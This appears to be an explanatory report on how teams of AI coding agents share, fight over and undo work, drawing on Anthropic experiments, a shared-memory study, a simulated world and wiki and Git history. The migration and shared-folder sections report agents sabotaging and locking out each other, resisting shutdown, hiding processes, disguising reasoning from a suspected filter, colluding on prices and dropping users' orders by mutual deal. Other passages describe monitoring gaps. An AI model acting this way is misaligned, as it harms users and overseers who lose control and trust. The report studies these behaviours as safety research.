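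There was also a practical reason to claim separate areas, since agents that run on the same model tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the experiment, in which all the agents started together, 18 of 30 created a branch named `mvp-game-loop`. In a team like that, an agent that posts "I'm taking the combat system" on the forum is marking territory in the everyday sense, but it is also saving everyone some work.

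The pull requests could provide better evidence than the score. Among those that changed existing files, Anthropic could check whether a file's main author opposed changes more often than other reviewers did, and whether that author later undid them. If main authors were no harsher than other reviewers, Opus 4.8's separation would be a division of labor.

Sonnet 5's agents wrote in each other's files and still merged most of what they proposed, so agents don't have to stay apart, as Opus 4.8's did, to get their code merged. This doesn't show that Sonnet 5's code was any better, since a swarm can merge bad code as easily as good code.

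### Agents readily use each other's results

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, found that agents use data saved by other agents almost whenever they see it. Agents that guarded their own results or distrusted those of others might be expected to leave that data alone. The researchers gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store where an agent could save a value under a name, list the names and read values back. The prompts presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

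Two of the four agents each needed a number that only the other could work out, because neither could see the other's starting number. In one group, the first agent had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the second had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Both had to report the product, 1,326. Each saved its own sum in the store under the name used in its task, `C_A` or `C_B`. When they listed the store again, each saw the other's entry, read it and submitted the right answer.

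The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a colleague rebuilt the experiment independently. Across both versions, an agent saw someone else's entry in a listing in 501 groups, and in 493 of those groups an agent then read an entry another had written. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 groups when they shared a store, and in none of 50 when each agent secretly had its own store. The corresponding counts in the rebuilt version were 47 and zero.

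Some models shared much less than others, which could look like hoarding. In the original version, the relevant agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash saved no intermediate results in any of 100 groups, but nobody had told them that anyone else might want those results. When the researchers put the missing halves in the store beforehand, the same model found and used them in all 50 groups. A small change of wording mattered more than any reluctance to share. GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in all 50 groups when told to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without that instruction.

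The same group of four also showed how one agent reacted when another overwrote its work. The other two agents had unrelated tasks, but both happened to save their answers under the name `eighth_term`, so the second agent's 77 replaced the first agent's 52. The first agent read the entry, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect", and submitted 52 without restoring its own value. It was about to finish and had no need to restore the entry, but a territorial agent might have done so anyway.

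This is only one case, and the agent didn't know it had a rival. Entries in the store carried no author, so the experiment can't show whether agents respect ownership. Adding an author's name to each entry would be an easy next step. If agents then read fewer of each other's entries, or began to restore their own, the names would probably be the cause.

### Territorial claims in a simulated world

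Agents sometimes claim territory outright when placed in a simulated world with land. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulation in which agents move around a 50-by-50 grid, eat, reproduce, steal energy from each other and die. They can also leave written notes, which any agent on the same square can read, change or destroy. Each run started with 20 agents, all using a version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Claude models then tagged the behavior recorded in the logs, with separate tags for claiming an area and for defending or patrolling one.

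Some of the notes clearly claimed territory. One, called "dominance marker 1", read: "This area is under my control. trespassers will be dealt with." But the study found that territorial claims and other hostile acts were rare, and that cooperation was much more common. Territoriality was highest in the runs with plentiful food, averaging 0.055 tags per agent, or about one for every 18 agents. In the same runs, clashes over territory averaged 0.233 per community of interacting agents.

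Agents defended land most when food was plentiful. According to the study, easy survival left them free to hold an area instead of cooperating. These agents also had a longer memory than those in the standard runs, which could have mattered. However, agents with the longer memory but scarce food were less territorial, so the food supply probably did make a difference. The finding is still tentative because each condition had only five runs.

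The rates are a poor guide to how coding agents behave, mainly because the researchers assigned most of the simulated agents personality traits, including dominance. They did this partly to counteract the cooperative manner that language models learn in training. If an agent's prompt describes it as highly dominant and it then puts up a warning to trespassers, it is partly following instructions.

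The claims were also about land, and *TerraLingua* had no tag for an agent defending a note it had written, which would be the closest equivalent of guarding a file. Its findings about notes point towards sharing. Agents kept extending earlier notes, and the longest chain of notes built on one another averaged 175 links in the standard runs. No agent lived longer than 100 time steps, so much of this work was on notes that others had left behind.

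### Do agents judge their own work more kindly?

A territorial agent could do the most harm in a real codebase as a reviewer, because a reviewer can keep others out without touching a file. No published experiment seems to test whether agents reject or rewrite a teammate's work because it isn't theirs. Anthropic came close in another study, in which 45 agents searched open-source software for security holes and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. But Anthropic reported how many holes the agents found, not how harshly they treated each other's reports.

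An experimenter could vary not only the author's name on a function but also who really wrote it.

| | Labeled as the agent's own | Labeled as a teammate's |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent wrote it** | Ordinary self-review | Own work under another name |
| **A teammate on a different model wrote it** | Another's work under its own name | Ordinary peer review |

In a fresh session, where the agent has no memory of writing anything, the experimenter would ask it to improve the code only where necessary and measure how much it changes. If the agent changes less of the code it wrote, regardless of the label, it prefers its own style. If it changes less of the code labeled as its own, regardless of who wrote it, it is responding to the label. Responding to the label would count as guarding only if the agent also undid a teammate's later, harmless edits.

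Another Anthropic result suggests that current models may yield too easily in groups. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but those on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents held facts rather than files, so their readiness to settle on what everyone already believed is only indirect evidence against territorial behavior.

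### Could training for individual credit make agents territorial?

Even if today's agents rarely guard their work, training could teach them to. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson (2026) of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, describes one way this might happen. A company might train several agents on a joint task and reward each according to how much it seemed to contribute. The agents would then have a reason to exaggerate their contributions and to disguise their work so that others couldn't "steal" it.

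Suppose the team's result will be worth 10 points and the payments agent expects 50% of the credit, or 5 points, if it keeps a useful piece of code to itself until the end. If it publishes the code early, the others can build on it and the result rises to 12 points, but a teammate who improves the code takes some of the credit. The payments agent's share then falls to 40%, or 4.8 points, so it has an incentive to withhold the code.

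| | Keep the code back | Publish it early |
|---|---|---|
| Team's result | 10 | 12 |
| Reward if every agent receives the team's score | 10 | 12 |
| Reward if agents split the score by credit | 50% of 10 = 5 | 40% of 12 = 4.8 |

Publishing code is clearly better under a shared reward, but an agent rewarded for individual credit does better by hiding its code, even though the team does worse. In general, the agent gains by hiding its code whenever publishing would shrink its share of the credit by a larger factor than it would increase the team's result. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach an agent to hold work back even if no one intends this and the agent has nothing like a feeling of ownership.

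Anderson offers this as a conjecture, without experimental support. Related evidence shows that training can make agents ruthless towards each other. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. But those agents were competing, while agents in a shared codebase are supposed to be on the same side.

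The training companies are publicly known to use may instead make agents less territorial. It teaches agents to work as subagents under a coordinating agent, and OpenAI believes this made its agents more inclined to defer to others. An agent that defers too readily may go along with a bad plan, but it is unlikely to resist other agents' changes to a file.

Companies would still have a reason to try individual credit. If every agent receives the team's score, an agent that does nothing gets the same reward as one that does all the work, so it is hard to determine during training which behavior to reinforce. The risk that individual credit leads agents to hide their work depends on how the grader assigns it. The risk would be smaller if the grader traced ideas back to whichever agent published them first, because publishing early would then protect that agent's share. Anderson doubts that a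 company could fix the problem just by adding a model to monitor for bad behavior, since agents that still benefit from hiding their work would be under pressure to hide it more subtly.

If the conjecture is right, the first signs would probably appear in the repository's history rather than in open fights over files. Agents would commit later, in larger pieces and with vaguer descriptions. Holding code back for hours would also cause more collisions, because others would have changed the project in the meantime.

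## What agents do when given incompatible orders

Agents that build a product together have little reason to fight over it unless their orders conflict. This can easily happen by mistake in a company where different people direct different agents. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of the same model received orders that could not all be fulfilled. They sabotaged each other's software and locked each other out of the server, although copies of the newest model nearly always made peace in the end.

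### Three migrations of one backend

Anthropic put a backend (the part of an online service that runs on a server) written in Python on a virtual machine. It then told three agents, each working from its own virtual machine, to migrate the backend to different programming languages, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. All three ran the same Claude model in Claude Code, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched the agents for four hours in each episode and ran 120 episodes for each model. It says that behavior it had seen in real use inspired the test.

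Three agents can each rewrite the same Python program in a different language without interfering with each other. They conflict when they deploy the results to the server, because a migration normally ends with the new version replacing the old one. Suppose the Rust agent finishes first and deploys its version. The Go agent finds an unfamiliar program where it expected the Python one, replaces it with its own and considers the job done. When the Rust agent next checks, its program is gone. At this point the overwriting is accidental, since neither agent knows about the other.

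According to Anthropic, all the models it tested quickly assumed that the program was missing because somebody was impeding their work on purpose, and didn't look for another explanation. They sabotaged the other agents while protecting their own work, and the sabotage escalated to what Anthropic calls "self-replicating malware". Agents disabled each other's accounts and automatically stopped rival programs. Some also disguised harmful code as another agent's work, so a person investigating could have blamed the wrong agent.

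At least some agents knew that the others might be legitimate colleagues. A Mythos Preview agent with root access (full administrator control) considered using it to take away the other agents' ability to deploy. In its reasoning, the agent called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues," then weighed that harm against endless competing deployments that would leave the server unusable.

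### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict finished.

| Ending | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent shuts the others out, for example by locking their accounts or removing their administrator rights |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict has reached none of these endings when the episode stops |

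The models differed greatly.

| Model | Usual ending | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Mostly force or no settlement | Dozens of episodes still unresolved at the end |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled | Usually within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled, sometimes by a truce that followed a lockout | Usually within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of episodes, sometimes after a lockout | Usually within two hours |

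Agents escaped the conflict when they recognized that the others had contradictory orders and meant no harm. Many then apologized in commit messages or text files, removed their malicious code, explained what had gone wrong and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent, which had hidden a background program, wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

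Mythos 5's 98% comes to about 118 of 120 episodes, so luck can't explain the gap between it and the two oldest models. But the figure measures only how the episodes ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent had already won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Those episodes presumably count as truces, although the other agents had just learned that a rival could remove them. A company would also care about the time before the truce. If an agent is locked out for an hour in the middle of a migration, its user can't continue the job during that hour, even if the agents later reach a truce.

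According to Anthropic, the Mythos models weren't strictly better at resolving conflicts, because they often locked the other agents out first. A model that is better at carrying out plans can also carry out a forceful one sooner. Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and how they will react. It blames the worst behavior of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to do so. It also wants models to have the judgment to stop and defer to a person when orders are ambiguous, but this is hard to combine with the ability to work unsupervised for hours.

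All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, which could have made truces easier because a Mythos 5 agent that proposed standing down was writing to two others that find the same arguments persuasive. But similarity doesn't always help. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. A mixed group of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 agents might do worse than either model's results suggest. If the Mythos 5 agents stood down while Opus 4.6 kept fighting, the server would go to the agent least willing to stop.

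### Contests that two users lost

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They compared the application's performance in each language, and the winner took over the codebase. In the example Anthropic gives, the Rust agent expected to win from the start. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against seeming to engage in "metric shopping", or choosing a measure because it favors your side. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

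An engineering team might well run the same kind of contest, and it certainly beats sabotage. Whether it picks the right language depends on why the users wanted a migration. Take a company with these three versions, where the figures are invented and the site never receives more than 500 requests a second:

| Version | Requests it can handle per second | Staff able to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
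| Rust | 9,000 | 1 |
| Go | 7,000 | 2 |
| TypeScript | 3,000 | 8 |

The Rust version is much faster than the other two, but all three are more than fast enough. The company should probably choose TypeScript, because if only one employee can repair a service, nobody can fix it while that employee is on holiday. An agent that knows only its own order can't properly weigh speed against ease of repair, and the agents also had a stake in which measure was used.

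The contest was good for the Rust agent's user, who got everything, and for anyone who depended on a working server. It was worse for the other two users. If the server could run only one version, at least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, so that loss is hardly the agents' fault. But the two losing agents gave in before their users heard about the conflict, which left those users no chance to argue for their language. The agents should have gotten their users' consent first, just as a lawyer needs a client's consent to accept a settlement, even one the lawyer thinks is fair.

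The agents could have kept most of the contest's benefits by treating its result as advice. They could have restored the Python version, saved the three rewrites on separate branches, and sent their users the test results and an explanation of the conflict. One of the people in charge could then have chosen a version, perhaps in a couple of minutes. The truces in which agents stood down and asked for a human came closer to this. The decision would have had to wait if nobody was on duty, but the Python backend already worked, so a day's delay would probably have done little harm. The agents had no settled procedure for ending disputes, as wikis do for their editors, and had to invent one during the conflict.

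Anthropic describes the tournament as a commitment device that the agents negotiated for themselves, and connects it to a loss of human oversight. The deal worked because each agent treated the others' agreement as enough authority to drop a person's order. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a smaller example. A subagent wanted to edit a running job and cited its supervising agent's instruction as approval, although both had acknowledged that the human had told them to leave that job alone.

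Deals between agents can also harm people who have no say in them, as happened to customers in another of Anthropic's August experiments. Between three and eight agents acted as sellers who paid the same wholesale price, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Because such deals can leave out the people they affect, the 98% truce rate shows only how often the agents came to terms, and not how many users would have accepted those terms.

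### A shared folder and a fight nobody ordered

Mythos 5 agents have also fought without contradictory orders. The June system card describes one case, which Anthropic found while monitoring its internal use of the model. Anthropic had set the agents to solve math problems, but the software that launched them sometimes accidentally started several in the same working directory, where they shared files, utilities and a limit on requests to an outside service.

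Many of these agents shut down the running programs of agents with which they shared resources, and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised some of their own processes and wrote scripts that kept shutting down other agents in the background. Some also began to disguise the wording of their reasoning, because they wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning it and shutting them down over particular words.

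These agents' orders were compatible, unlike those for the three migrations, because one agent could solve its math problem without stopping another from solving a different one. They did compete for the request limit. The fight could also have begun as an attempt at cleanup. An agent that finds a process much like its own, and has no record of starting it, may reasonably assume it was left over from a crashed run and shut it down. Anthropic says that some of the scripts targeted "duplicate" processes, which fits this explanation. After that, an agent that keeps getting shut down has a practical reason to defend itself, because it can't solve anything while it isn't running.

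Agents competing for a scarce shared resource can make it nearly unusable without any hostility, as each tries to get its own work done. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with automated requests, up to 30 a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

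Anthropic observed only one case like the shared folder, and puts the rate of such behavior below 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. The case involved many agents, and the monitoring may have missed others. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the company's account of its monitoring as of the summer. One of the two main monitors covered a quarter of the coding traffic in which a tool call might have a significant effect, and researchers read roughly 50 of the flagged transcripts a week. In two of the tests, a filter that removes false alarms also discarded most of the true ones. Thezvi adds that Anthropic discovered only on a later review that a model had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 evaluation runs. The one observed case also comes from a single company, so it is weak evidence about developers elsewhere who run several sessions in one folder.

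The case is far less serious than the disasters Anthropic rates in its formal risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) maintains that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, although the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, in which models broke into real systems during tests.

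### Are these agents territorial?

"Turf war" is Anthropic's own phrase, and it suggests that the agents are territorial by disposition. Drawing that conclusion from the two cases requires accepting four claims, some better supported than others.

In the migration experiment, the agents clearly knew they were attacking somebody else's work. They made plans to remove one another's access, and some later apologized in writing for their malicious behavior. It is doubtful that the agents in the shared folder knew, since some of them didn't understand what was shutting them down and blamed an unrelated filter.

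**They went further than their tasks required.** This is true if the tasks are read sensibly rather than literally. Read literally, an order to migrate a backend to Rust remains unfulfilled as long as somebody keeps replacing the Rust version, so removing them is part of the job. Anthropic compares such literalism to the order "buy me new shoes", which any sensible person takes to include the right size and a reasonable price. Similarly, nobody who orders a migration wants colleagues locked out of their accounts, so on the sensible reading the lockouts were territorial actions as defined earlier.

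The experiment can't establish that the agents defended their work because it was their own. As long as the orders conflict, an agent protecting its own version behaves exactly like an agent obeying its user. Their later behavior counts somewhat against attachment. Agents dismantled their own defenses once they understood the situation, and the losers of the tournaments handed over the codebase. The Go agent gave up its program after learning that Rust was faster, which would be surprising if it had cared about the program for being its own.

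The evidence mostly suggests that agents would not behave this way in ordinary shared work. Anthropic's game-building agents tended to abandon conflicting pull requests or keep to separate files, and agents with a shared store of values readily used each other's results. The exception is the shared folder case, which involved a scarce resource and a fault in the launching software.

The experiments so far support only the conclusion that current models can behave territorially when others keep undoing their work. At least three explanations other than attachment to the work could account for this behavior.

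The best-supported explanation is that agents pursue their orders literally. In the June system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. It found few examples, even debatable ones, of the model taking misaligned actions entirely on its own initiative. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern. Anthropic caught the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and judged that it was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. These results come from internal use, where contradictory orders are presumably rare, so they can't show how Opus 5 would have handled the three migrations. The question matters more as models improve. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds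 Mythos 5 at cybersecurity tasks, and an agent with those skills would have more ways to win a conflict with other agents by force.

Agents may also mistake interference for malice. Anthropic says that its agents assumed deliberate obstruction early on, and that recognizing the real cause helped them stop. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* implies that the agents are suspicious by temperament, which fits poorly with another of Anthropic's tests. In that test, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts. One scout regularly lied, and the agent had no warning that this could happen. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Agents can apparently be too trusting of a colleague who sends false reports and too suspicious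 of one who silently replaces their program. The tests differ in many ways, but a program that vanishes without explanation leaves an agent much more to guess about than a message does.

The setup may explain much of the destructive behavior. Anthropic gave the agents orders that could not all be carried out and didn't tell them about each other, and at least some of them had root access. Without root access, they could still have replaced one another's programs, but locking anyone out would have been much harder, which is one reason to remove privileges that an agent doesn't need. The experiment is still fair, because real companies also grant too much access and give conflicting instructions. But because Anthropic created the conflict, the results describe what happens in one and can't show how often such conflicts arise.

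Some agents may not have believed that the server was real. When Anthropic later recreated the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests, models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic doesn't say how common that belief was among the migration agents, though the one that worried about "real colleagues" evidently took the risk of real harm seriously. In the same investigation, Mythos 5 stood out for doing badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, which complicates its reputation as a peacemaker.

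None of these explanations excuses the behavior. The August risk report, as quoted by thezvi, defines misalignment partly by whether a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find the model's behavior clearly objectionable. Malware disguised as a colleague's work meets that criterion whatever the motive, but the motive matters for choosing a remedy. If agents take orders too literally, developers can train them to report an impossible task and stop. If they mistake colleagues for attackers, telling them who else is working on the server and why may be enough. Neither measure would do much about an agent that guards its work for its own sake.

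### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could test these explanations by rerunning the migration with one change at a time.

| Change | If the sabotage stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents migrate the backend to the same language | The contradictory orders caused it | Agents fight even when they want the same result |
| Each agent learns at the start that two others have legitimate but conflicting orders | Agents had mistaken interference for malice | Agents sabotage others they know to be colleagues |
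| No other agents are present, but a clearly labeled maintenance program keeps restoring the Python version | Agents fight only with rivals | Agents attack anything that obstructs their order |
| The agents have ordinary accounts instead of root access | Easy access made the sabotage possible | Agents look for other ways to exclude each other |
| Once an agent's version is live, its user says that any language is now fine, and another agent then replaces it | The agent was defending its order | The agent may be defending its own work |

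Changing one factor at a time could still miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, an agent with root access might lock others out only if it also believes they are hostile. To detect this, Anthropic could test every combination of conflicting or matching orders, informed or uninformed agents, and root or ordinary accounts, which makes eight versions of the experiment. At 120 episodes each, they would require 960 episodes per model, or 11,520 agent-hours if every episode has three agents and lasts the full four hours.

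Releasing an agent from its order would take much less work, since it adds only a message or two to an existing experiment, and it addresses attachment most directly. The agent would have to believe it had been released, and the replacement would have to work as well as the original, since otherwise the agent could have a good reason to object. If the agent then restored its own version or locked the other agent out, its orders could no longer explain that behavior.

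## Undoing edits

Wikipedia lets almost anyone change almost any article and handles bad edits mostly by making them easy to undo. Git protects programmers in much the same way. Both work well for people, but AI agents edit faster, rely on each other's changes sooner, and often change things that neither records.

### How a wiki restores a page

With each version of a page, a wiki records the time, the author and any comment the author left. A revert can restore an earlier version wholly or in part. Wikipedia's help page on reverting, *Help:Reverting*, describes several ways to do it. Suppose the shop keeps its returns policy on a wiki, and the page has this history:

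| Version | Editor | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Writes the policy |
| 2 | Ben | Adds a section on refunds |
| 3 | A vandal | Deletes the refunds section |
| 4 | Ana | Corrects the shop's phone number |

Ben can open version 2 and save it again, but this restores the wrong phone number along with the refunds section. Clicking "undo" beside version 3 is better because it removes that edit and keeps the later one. If a later edit had changed the same passage or one close to it, the undo would fail, and Ben would have to combine the versions by hand. According to the help page, this can take hours when good and bad edits are mixed.

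Rollback is faster and cruder because one click removes all of the last editor's most recent consecutive edits, with no preview. It wouldn't help Ben here because Ana edited the page last. If somebody saves a new edit just before the click, the wiki shows an error and keeps the new edit. Wikipedia gives rollback only to administrators and approved editors, and can take it away from those who misuse it.

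Each of these methods adds a new version to the history and deletes nothing from it, so anyone can undo a mistaken revert too.

### Why open editing survives

Blanking an article takes a vandal a few seconds, and restoring it takes an alert editor no longer. A wiki can therefore stay open to everyone, the argument goes, because repair costs less than damage. This requires four things to be true:

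1. The wiki keeps every state of the page.
2. Restoring an old state is cheap.
3. Somebody notices the damage before others build on it.
4. The effects of the damage stay inside the wiki.

Early measurements of Wikipedia mostly support the argument. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) reports 3,574 mass deletions up to May 2003, defined as edits that left a page at least 90% smaller than it had once been. Half of them lasted no more than 2.8 minutes. For the 47 that also left a particular obscenity on the page, the median was 1.7 minutes. But the mean for all mass deletions was 7.7 days, because a minority survived for a very long time.

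*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) estimated how often readers saw damaged articles. Of about 2.1 million incidents of damage between 2002 and 2006, editors repaired 42% within roughly one view of the page, while 11% lasted for more than 100 views. Over the whole period, about 1 view in 270 showed a damaged article. By October 2006, the rate was about 1 in 150. These figures are approximate because the researchers identified damage from the comments of editors who reverted it. Human judges checked a sample of reverted versions and found that this method had caught 62% of the damaged ones.

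Damage lasted longest in articles that people rarely edited, or where someone repaired only part of it. In 2006, the article "Message" stayed blank for 35 hours and was viewed about 120,000 times in that state. People edited it only about once every 19 days. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction of the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false text. The next day, someone removed the false text without restoring the introduction, and five more versions followed before anyone fully repaired the article in February 2006.

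Even on Wikipedia, readers saw damaged articles an estimated 188 million times, or 1 view in 270, and restoring an article doesn't correct what those readers now believe. An encyclopedia can tolerate damage at this rate, but a payment system probably couldn't.

### What Git can bring back

Git keeps every commit much as a wiki keeps every version, and has three main commands for going back.

| Command | What it does | What it restores |
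|---|---|---|
| `git revert` | Adds a new commit that reverses an older one | The lines that the older commit changed |
| `git reset --hard` | Moves the current branch to another commit and makes tracked files match it | The whole project as of that commit; any later commits drop off the branch |
| `git reflog` | Lists the commits that the branch pointed to recently | Nothing by itself, but it shows where to find commits that a reset dropped |

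An agent that resets a branch too far can look up the dropped commit in the reflog and reset to it again. But the reflog exists only in that copy of the repository, and by default Git discards entries for dropped commits after about 30 days.

All three commands work on commits, so none could recover rulestack's 25 uncommitted drafts. A wiki creates a version at every save, but a coding agent may save a file dozens of times between commits.

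A revert can also succeed and still break the project. Suppose the shop's agents make these three commits:

| Commit | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Payments | Replaces `timeout_seconds` with `timeout_ms`, and adds a retry that charges some customers twice |
| B | Search | Makes `search.js` give up on a slow search after `timeout_ms` |
| C | Cleanup | Removes a duplicate limit from `alerts.js`, which now warns staff when a request takes longer than `timeout_ms` |

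When somebody notices the double charges and reverts A, Git finds no conflict, since B and C changed other files. But the revert removes `timeout_ms`. In JavaScript, a timer with an undefined delay fires almost at once, so every search times out immediately. A comparison with an undefined value is always false, so staff never get another warning. The broken search is obvious within minutes, but the missing warnings could go unnoticed for months.

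The team could revert C, B and A in that order, which leaves a working project but throws away two good changes. It could instead revert only A and adapt the other two files to the old setting. Leaving A in place and removing only the faulty retry would take the least work, but somebody would have to understand the commit instead of just undoing it.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of hidden dependency in Django, a web framework. One agent deletes an attribute called `providing_args`, which another agent's debugging code still reads. Both agents finish their tasks successfully, and the fault appears only when the tests run on the combined code.

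### Does repair stay cheap when agents do the editing?

AI teams weaken all four premises, though not equally.

Git's undo commands may reverse less of what agents do than users expect. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, scripted five kinds of failed agent step, undid each one, and checked whether work could resume. After Git's restore and reset commands, the folder still had a median of 73 differences from the original, partly because these commands ignore files Git doesn't track, and work couldn't resume in any of the 15 trials. When the researchers also deleted the untracked files, work could resume in 12 of 15. Altered file permissions caused the other three failures. The researchers deliberately chose awkward cases, so these figures aren't typical rates. In a shared folder, deleting untracked files would also delete a colleague's new files.

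Agents can restore a version as easily as people can, and may adapt dependent code more easily, since an agent could update `search.js` and `alerts.js` in minutes. Agents also don't leave a project because somebody reverted their edits. But reverting creates a new difficulty, because it changes the file and not the copies in other agents' context windows. If the search agent read `timeout_ms` before the revert, it may keep using that name in new code. If it saves an old copy of the payments code, the double charges return. Mraz and colleagues therefore argue that undoing a bad write must also invalidate the decisions agents based on it.

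The weakest premise is probably that somebody will notice the damage in time. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, a swarm of 80 agents opened 980 pull requests in 12 hours. One person reviewing without a break would have had 44 seconds for each. Priedhorsky and colleagues allowed 30 seconds to judge a Wikipedia edit. At that rate, checking each of the 280,000 daily edits once would have taken 28,000 volunteers five minutes a day each. Wikipedia could hope to find those volunteers among its readers, but a company has only its engineers to review changes. Automatic checks can do some of this work. On Wikipedia, the share of page views that showed damaged content dropped when repair bots came into wide use in 2006.

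Agents may not wait even for an automatic check. In coding tests by Mraz and colleagues, agents working in parallel sometimes read another agent's output before that agent had finished its task. This happened more often as the researchers relaxed the order in which tasks had to run. On Wikipedia, it took a day for somebody to edit on top of the damage to Daniel Baldwin's article, but an agent could build on a bad commit in less than a minute.

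Agents with access to databases, email or payments can also cause harm that can't be undone from a page's history. For example, even perfect version control of the code would not have restored the PocketOS database.

### Automatic snapshots

A harness can save copies itself, without relying on an agent to commit. The simplest method, which Claude Code uses, is to copy each file before the agent edits it. A more careful method also checks that a copy works before treating it as safe to restore.

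*ProgramGym* (2026) does this for agents that rebuild existing programs over many rounds. After each round, the system exports the committed source code and compiles it outside the agents' workspace. If the code compiles, the system stores that version as a recovery point. Otherwise, a fresh session retries the round, and if that also fails, the system restores the last version that compiled. This limits how long a broken build can last, but it wouldn't have caught the shop's double-charging code, which would have compiled.

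Restoring a snapshot of a shared folder, like restoring an old wiki page, removes every edit made since. If the payments agent fails at 10:10 and the harness restores the folder from 10:00, the search agent's edit from 10:05 is lost. To avoid this, the harness needs to record which agent made each change, or let each agent work in its own copy until its changes pass a check.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that takes the separate-copy approach. The agent explores, acts and validates in short cycles, and a cycle's changes are added to the workspace only if they pass validation. The system also removes failed attempts from the agent's memory, which addresses stale copies in the context window, at least for the agent that failed. The agent scored 10.6% better than others on data-analysis benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure the quality of its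 answers, not how well the undoing works.

### Compensating for what can't be restored

Nobody can restore an earlier version of a bank or a courier company. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas*, which divide a long job into smaller steps and pair each step with an action that compensates for it. Suppose an agent at the shop handles a special order:

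| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the customer's card | Refund the card |
| 2 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |
| 3 | Order the item from a supplier | Cancel the order |

If the supplier has run out, step 3 fails. The system then cancels the courier and refunds the card, in that order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. This doesn't fully restore the original state. The customer sees a charge and a refund, the courier may keep a fee, and anyone who checked before the cancellation saw an order that no longer exists.

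Undoing an agent's actions on outside services would work well only if those services cooperated. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every request an agent sends to a service should return instructions for undoing it, including any deadline. If a booking relies on two services, one that allows cancellation for 24 hours and one that allows it for two hours, the agent would learn that it has two hours to cancel. Some services could reverse an action but not the payment for it, and others could reverse nothing.

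*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to teams of agents and orders the compensations using a record of which steps depend on which. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves more of the compensation work out of the language model. Its software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensations in reverse order.

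The researchers tested both systems on a task in which an agent books flights for three people. The third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. The researchers had to modify SagaLLM to get it working. Agents without either system never succeeded. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and newer models may do better, but these models did not reliably undo two bookings.

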